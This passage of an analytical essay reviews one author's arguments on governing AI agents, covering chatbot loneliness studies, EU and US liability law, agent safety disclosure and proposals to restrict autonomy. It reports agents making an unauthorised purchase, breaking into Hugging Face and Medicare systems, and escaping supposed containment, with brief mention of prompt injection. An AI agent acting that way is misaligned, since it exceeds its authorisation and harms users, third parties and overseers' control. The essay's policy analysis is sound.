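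The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

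People who used ChatGPT for longer ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so this does not show that longer use caused the harm. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. The correlation between usage time and the change in socialising was −0.217, so usage time accounted for only about 5% of the variation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT's effects are hard to separate from those of holidays or the season.

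Joshi writes that extended use by lonelier people correlated with negative effects on their well-being. Phang and colleagues found that longer use and initial loneliness were each associated with worse outcomes, so her summary is a little more specific than their main finding.

The random assignment gives a better test of human-like design, and the results partly count against Joshi's argument. After adjusting for usage time, Fang and colleagues found that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. Text users also disclosed more about themselves. Fang and colleagues conclude that a more human-like design does not necessarily lead to more emotional engagement or worse outcomes.

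However, that adjustment may hide part of the effect. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day on ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If an appealing voice makes people talk for longer, comparing the groups at equal usage times leaves out any harm from the extra use. The text version was also quite human-like, and gave empathetic responses more often than either voice, so the trial did not compare a human-like chatbot with a plainly mechanical one. It also did not test whether people approve an agent's actions more readily when it seems friendly.

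In the interview with Siegel Family Endowment, Joshi acknowledges that people report finding human-like systems more useful, and that thoughtful experts, including people on her own teams, have valid disagreements about how human AI should seem. The evidence does not settle these disagreements. A friendly manner might help an isolated person finish a difficult benefits application, but it could also help sell them insurance they don't need. Letting users adjust how friendly a system seems would help some people, but Phang and colleagues found that a small group accounted for much of the emotional use of ChatGPT, and those users may be the least willing to make it less friendly.

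## Responsibility for harm and what Joshi asks of companies and lawmakers

Joshi's last question to developers is what responsibilities they have when an agent causes harm. Joshi writes that most developers disclaim responsibility in advance by supplying their products "as-is". This means the customer accepts the product with any faults, and the company promises nothing about how well it will work.

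Joshi criticises companies that call their agents "research previews" or "prototypes" while including them in their premium plans. OpenAI, for instance, launched Operator in January 2025 as a research preview for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Joshi suspects that the label lets companies profit from an early release and avoid accountability if it goes wrong.

Her third premise concerns the law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Joshi says it would have let consumers sue for damage caused by the fault or omission of a developer, provider or user. She concludes that developers seek to keep the profits from agents while the public carries the risks, which "seems neither just nor sustainable".

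These premises don't fully support the conclusion. An "as-is" clause generally binds only people who agreed to it, and the owner of a website damaged by someone else's agent never did. Withdrawing a proposed law also leaves existing law in place. People could already sue for negligence or breach of contract, although it was unclear how courts would apply those rules to agents. Joshi's claim that liability "remains undefined" is therefore correct only if she means that it is unsettled, not that it doesn't exist.

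She also worries about how developers will make money from agents. Consumer technology companies have mostly relied on behavioural advertising, which targets people according to what they do online, and Joshi asks what duty of care developers would owe their users. If a hotel chain paid a developer to have its agent favour the chain's rooms, each user might lose a few dollars per booking and never find out, so lawsuits are unlikely to stop the practice.

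### Developer, deployer and user

Joshi asks when developers, deployers and others in the supply chain should accept responsibility, but she proposes no liability rule. She writes that developers remain "ultimately responsible for the products they build", but a court would still need to know which harms that covers and whether a careless user shares the loss.

Responsibility for Operator's unauthorised egg purchase is fairly easy to assign, because OpenAI both developed and deployed the agent. The user could base a claim against OpenAI on Operator's failure to get confirmation before buying, though a court might reduce any compensation because the user had given the agent access to saved cards.

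Suppose instead that a supermarket had put the agent in its own app, under its own name, and turned off confirmations for orders under $50. As the deployer, the supermarket would have made the choice that let the order through, but it could not have inspected the model that misread the request. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in tools that businesses use to build their own agents. The company that sells the tool cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot examine the model's behaviour, so neither fully controls the finished agent.

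### What the new European rules cover

Joshi does not mention another relevant law, the revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), which the EU had already adopted when she wrote her article. The directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

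Within its scope, the directive largely addresses Joshi's first two premises. A company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, so an "as-is" clause gives no protection. Calling the product a research preview probably won't help either, since the directive covers anything supplied as part of a commercial activity, even for free. A business that presents itself as an agent's manufacturer by putting its name on the agent is treated as the manufacturer, and this would apply to the supermarket. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and that could include the developer of the underlying model.

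Several other provisions suit agents well. If a defect and an attacker together cause the damage, the attacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability, which matters for prompt injection. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the company must disclose relevant evidence. If it fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can rebut this. The company can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That would be hard to argue about prompt injection, which developers have discussed publicly for years.

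The directive does much less about the harms Joshi mentions, which are financial loss, clinical misdiagnosis and emotional harm. It covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. A misdiagnosis would count if it led to physical injury, and emotional harm would count only if it amounted to medically recognised damage to psychological health. Joshi's complaint still stands for purely financial losses, which the directive does not cover. A user could not recover the price of unwanted eggs or the loss from an unauthorised share sale. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French article on the directive, also points out this exclusion and reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer.

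Agents already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Developers often replace the model inside an agent. Unless product-safety rules set another test, a new model would count as a substantial modification only if it changed the product in a way the original risk assessment had not foreseen and also altered or increased the danger. Whether a particular replacement meets that test could be disputed for years.

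Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want to revive the withdrawn directive and called for a new AI liability act in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development as well. Such an act would fill a gap, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and only individuals can claim under the product directive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

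Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, already provides a full set of rules. The Act has become easier to enforce. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that since 2 August the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. But fines do not compensate the people an agent has harmed, so Kokalari's reply does not address the main complaint.

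### Who is responsible under American law

California's law AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The person suing must still prove the rest of the case, and defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame. In a lawsuit over the eggs, OpenAI could not argue that Operator had acted on its own, but it could argue that the user was partly to blame.

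The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has considered the narrower question of who "accesses" a website when an agent visits it. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Amazon wanted to keep the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop for its user, off Amazon's site. On 4 August 2026 the court lifted a temporary ban on the assistant because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win under that law. In September the court rejected a further request by Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

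WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. They held that the assistant, as a tool, cannot itself access Amazon in the legal sense because the Act refers to access by a person.

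The ruling is narrow and may not confirm Joshi's fear that companies will leave the risks to their users. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm). Users still have some reason to worry. The court noted that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service for users, and Eric Goldman, the blog's host, asks in a comment whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users.

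ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, as Staufer and colleagues note, so the reasoning that helped Perplexity may not help OpenAI. It would be odd if responsibility depended on where a browser runs, since few users know where that is and the location has little to do with who could have prevented the harm.

Hacking law fits even less well when agents break into other companies' systems during tests. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general consensus that OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to have violated the Act, partly because the Act requires intentional access and no person decided to break in. Under that law, the more an agent does without instructions, the harder it may be to hold anyone responsible.

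### The Medicare breach as a test of openness

Liability does little for people who do not know that an agent has harmed them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not find out until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

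The delay supports Joshi's call for openness, but it also shows a gap in her proposals. She mainly wants developers to explain how their products work and how they have tested them. The Australian government could not have learned from even a thorough safety report published in May that an agent had entered its portal in June. A duty to notify affected organisations within a fixed time would have been more useful. Joshi includes monitoring real-world harms among the challenges of governing agents, but she does not propose such a duty.

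A notification deadline would help only if developers noticed what their agents had done. Anthropic discovered its own agents' break-ins only when it went back to look after the Hugging Face incident, according to Techdirt. So the law would also have to require developers to keep adequate records and check them.

### How much developers disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index provides the best evidence for Joshi's complaint that developers disclose too little. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 widely used or otherwise prominent agents from 95 candidates. All were general-purpose products that could carry out tasks with limited supervision. The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, or 1,350 in total, using public sources and correspondence with developers. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry. The index describes the agents as of 31 December 2025.

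Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, making 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (about 8%), so developers disclosed much more about other aspects of their products.

For business agents, 66% of the safety entries were blank, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat-based agents. Only four of the 30 agents had a safety document written for the agent itself rather than for its underlying model. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Anthropic's Claude Code had information for all eight safety items, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information for only one.

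A company with a blank entry may have tested its agent and kept the results private. The researchers did not test the agents themselves, and they counted only information specific to each agent, so a developer could publish a long safety report on its model and still have many blanks. This standard is strict but reasonable, because a model that is safe in a chat window may become dangerous when someone connects it to a bank account.

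The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and four offered substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and that policymakers may need to impose structured requirements.

### What Joshi wants companies and lawmakers to do

Joshi wants companies to support their safety claims with evidence and stop releasing powerful agents as research prototypes with opaque assurances. She also wants them to invite public interest experts to contribute early enough to change the products, and to work with civil society, academics and policymakers on shared standards. She applies the same approach to particular risks in her questions about the 88% figure and her recommendations on memory.

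Companies could object that publishing details of successful attacks would help criminals. They could avoid much of that risk by sharing those details only with trusted testers while publishing their test methods and failure rates.

The objection to ending research previews is stronger, because a limited release can reveal faults that internal tests missed, as the egg purchase did. But a company can learn from early users and still compensate them when its agent makes a mistake. Joshi's criticism is most persuasive when a company charges for a preview, publishes little evidence that it is safe, and leaves customers to bear the losses.

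Her guidance to lawmakers is much less detailed. She writes that governing agents will require new work on legal and technical infrastructure, including safety standards for access to models and their deployment, and effective public oversight. She does not say who should set the standards, which agents they should cover or what penalties should apply. She raises legal duties mainly as a fallback, asking what mechanisms society would need if companies refused to accept responsibility voluntarily.

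In her interview with Siegel Family Endowment, Joshi says researchers and public interest groups are working in an "information vacuum", and that without more transparency, policy debates may be speculative or misdirected. But she warns that correcting course will become much harder once agents are deeply embedded in society.

Those two concerns conflict. If lawmakers wait for companies to volunteer information, they may still not have it when agents are in widespread use. They could avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish safety results now, even before deciding who should pay for each kind of harm. Joshi does not explicitly propose this, but it fits her argument and the findings of the AI Agent Index.

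### Whether to ban some agents or gather evidence first

Other researchers want developers to avoid building the most autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) divide AI systems into five levels by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the system can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. The researchers, who all worked at Hugging Face, compare the benefits and risks at these levels for 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency.

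They found that giving up more control brought more risk, and saw no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify it. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, with reliable ways for people to override them and new methods to verify that the agents stay within their limits. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People checked other warning systems and discovered the mistake.

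Their proposal would not address many of Joshi's concerns. An agent that can only choose among approved tools would fall below their highest level of autonomy, but it could still buy the wrong item or leak medical information. The boundary is also hard to maintain, because a developer may wrongly believe that an agent can run code only inside a closed environment, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in. That incident strengthens their warning about losing control, but it also means a ban on full autonomy would depend on how well developers can contain their agents.

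Joshi mentions experts who want to halt highly autonomous agents until society catches up, but she thinks market conditions make a halt unlikely. Companies have billions of dollars at stake in agents, and most are speeding up deployment. Her prediction doesn't imply that a halt would be wrong. The same financial pressure works against Joshi's own demands, since safety disclosures can put off customers and legal duties can be expensive. Her demands are still easier to meet than a halt, because companies can publish test results without giving up the product.

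The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, places more emphasis on research in *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*. It recommends that policymakers gather evidence before advancing prescriptive rules. They could do this with testbeds and sandboxes, which let companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. The paper's research agenda has 12 main questions and 45 more detailed ones about how agents work, what effects they have, and which policies would help.

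Joshi agrees that policymakers need better information, but she puts more of the burden on developers to supply it. The partnership's approach avoids rules that might soon be obsolete, but it is less convincing as a reason to delay all legal requirements. The partnership argued that reliability and security problems had slowed the adoption of agents, which gave governments time to prepare, but the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches happened before governments had finished. Sandboxes also reveal little about agents that companies choose not to submit. A duty to report serious incidents would provide evidence about those agents too, without dictating how developers build them.
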